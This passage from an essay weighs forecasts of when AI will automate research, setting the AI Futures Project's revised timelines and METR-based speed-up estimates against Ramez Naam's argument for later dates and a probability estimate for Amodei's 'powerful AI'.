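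LeCun deserves some credit for a point he made on the Big Technology Podcast that articles about the interview rarely mention. He said the hard part comes after an impressive demonstration, when a company tries to make a system reliable enough to use. He recalled Watson, which IBM promoted for hospitals and later sold off in parts, and the expert systems of the 1980s, which succeeded only in narrow fields. AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than those examples would suggest. But AI has not had a large effect on the economy so far, which is what LeCun and most forecasters would have expected.

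### Why some forecasters now say 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. The group's members have since moved their forecast dates both earlier and later.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely single year for AI to automate coding |
| December 2025 | Project leader Daniel Kokotajlo says "around 2030", and the group's model gives 2034 for superintelligence |
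| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo moves automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

Kokotajlo explained in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. The most likely single year for an event can come well before the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening, because the remaining probability may be spread over many later years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates closer again, three months after the group released its model.

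The group has checked its own scenario against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Revenue, however, exceeded the prediction. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was about $65 billion.

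In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the group's shortest forecast for a superhuman AI researcher since the scenario. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely entirely on it than on the world's best human researchers working without it. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second milestone is close to Amodei's powerful AI, and the group gives it at least as high a probability as he does. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

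Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. They calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it, which was about five months ahead of the scenario. Simple extrapolations of various trends gave dates for the superhuman researcher from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

They also used their own model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only the futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Half of these had a superhuman researcher by February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had that speed-up, so the result depends on a few unusual ones. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later.

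Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly, may have made errors and could not confidently explain why their model had been so wrong. The agreement between the methods is also less impressive than it seems, because they rely heavily on the same evidence from one company, some of which is employees' guesses about their own productivity.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, and links the change in mood to AI's effect on AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Both timelines are compatible with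 LeCun's two-year limit, but they leave little time for a new design to overtake LLMs.

### The case for later dates

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is improving quickly but thinks these forecasters are measuring the wrong thing. He says their predictions were often "stunningly accurate" and were made when nobody outside the companies had data from real work. That data now exists, and he thinks it points to much slower progress. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* predicted AI would complete real research tasks more than 100 times longer than those it could actually complete. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

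Fast doubling can close even a gap this large. OpenAI's agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes. Amodei's powerful AI has to handle tasks that take weeks, and a 40-hour working week is 150 times as long as 16 minutes, or a little over seven doublings. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would handle week-long tasks in early 2029, the end of Amodei's range. At the older rate of one every seven months, they would do so in early 2031. If progress on real work is as slow as Naam believes, the date would be later still.

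The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether gains in real work will follow gains on benchmarks after a delay. They did in mathematics, where the best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025 and an LLM had solved a well-known open problem within five months. Todd had expected a larger gap between problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

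Naam points out that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark. The forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit a similar difficulty in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They write that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company could dismiss its programmers, or whether any horizon would be long enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. Three-quarters of the researchers who answered AAAI's question on evaluation agreed that a lack of rigour in testing AI was holding back research.

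The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how a single achievement can mislead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into a computer in order to prove the hypothesis. After Alpöge's announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky said this was the result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. An AI model helped produce the proof, but agents from the same generation of models still fail at many tasks that take a researcher 15 minutes.

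Amodei's forecast is also harder to meet than any benchmark forecast because it requires six things at once. If AI had an 80% chance of reaching each property by the end of 2028, and the six were independent, the chance of all six would be

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%.

The properties aren't independent, since better reasoning helps with nearly all of them, so the true probability would be higher. But it could not exceed the probability of achieving the hardest one, which may well be outdoing the best humans at every kind of remote work, including jobs for which nobody has worked out how to write a test.
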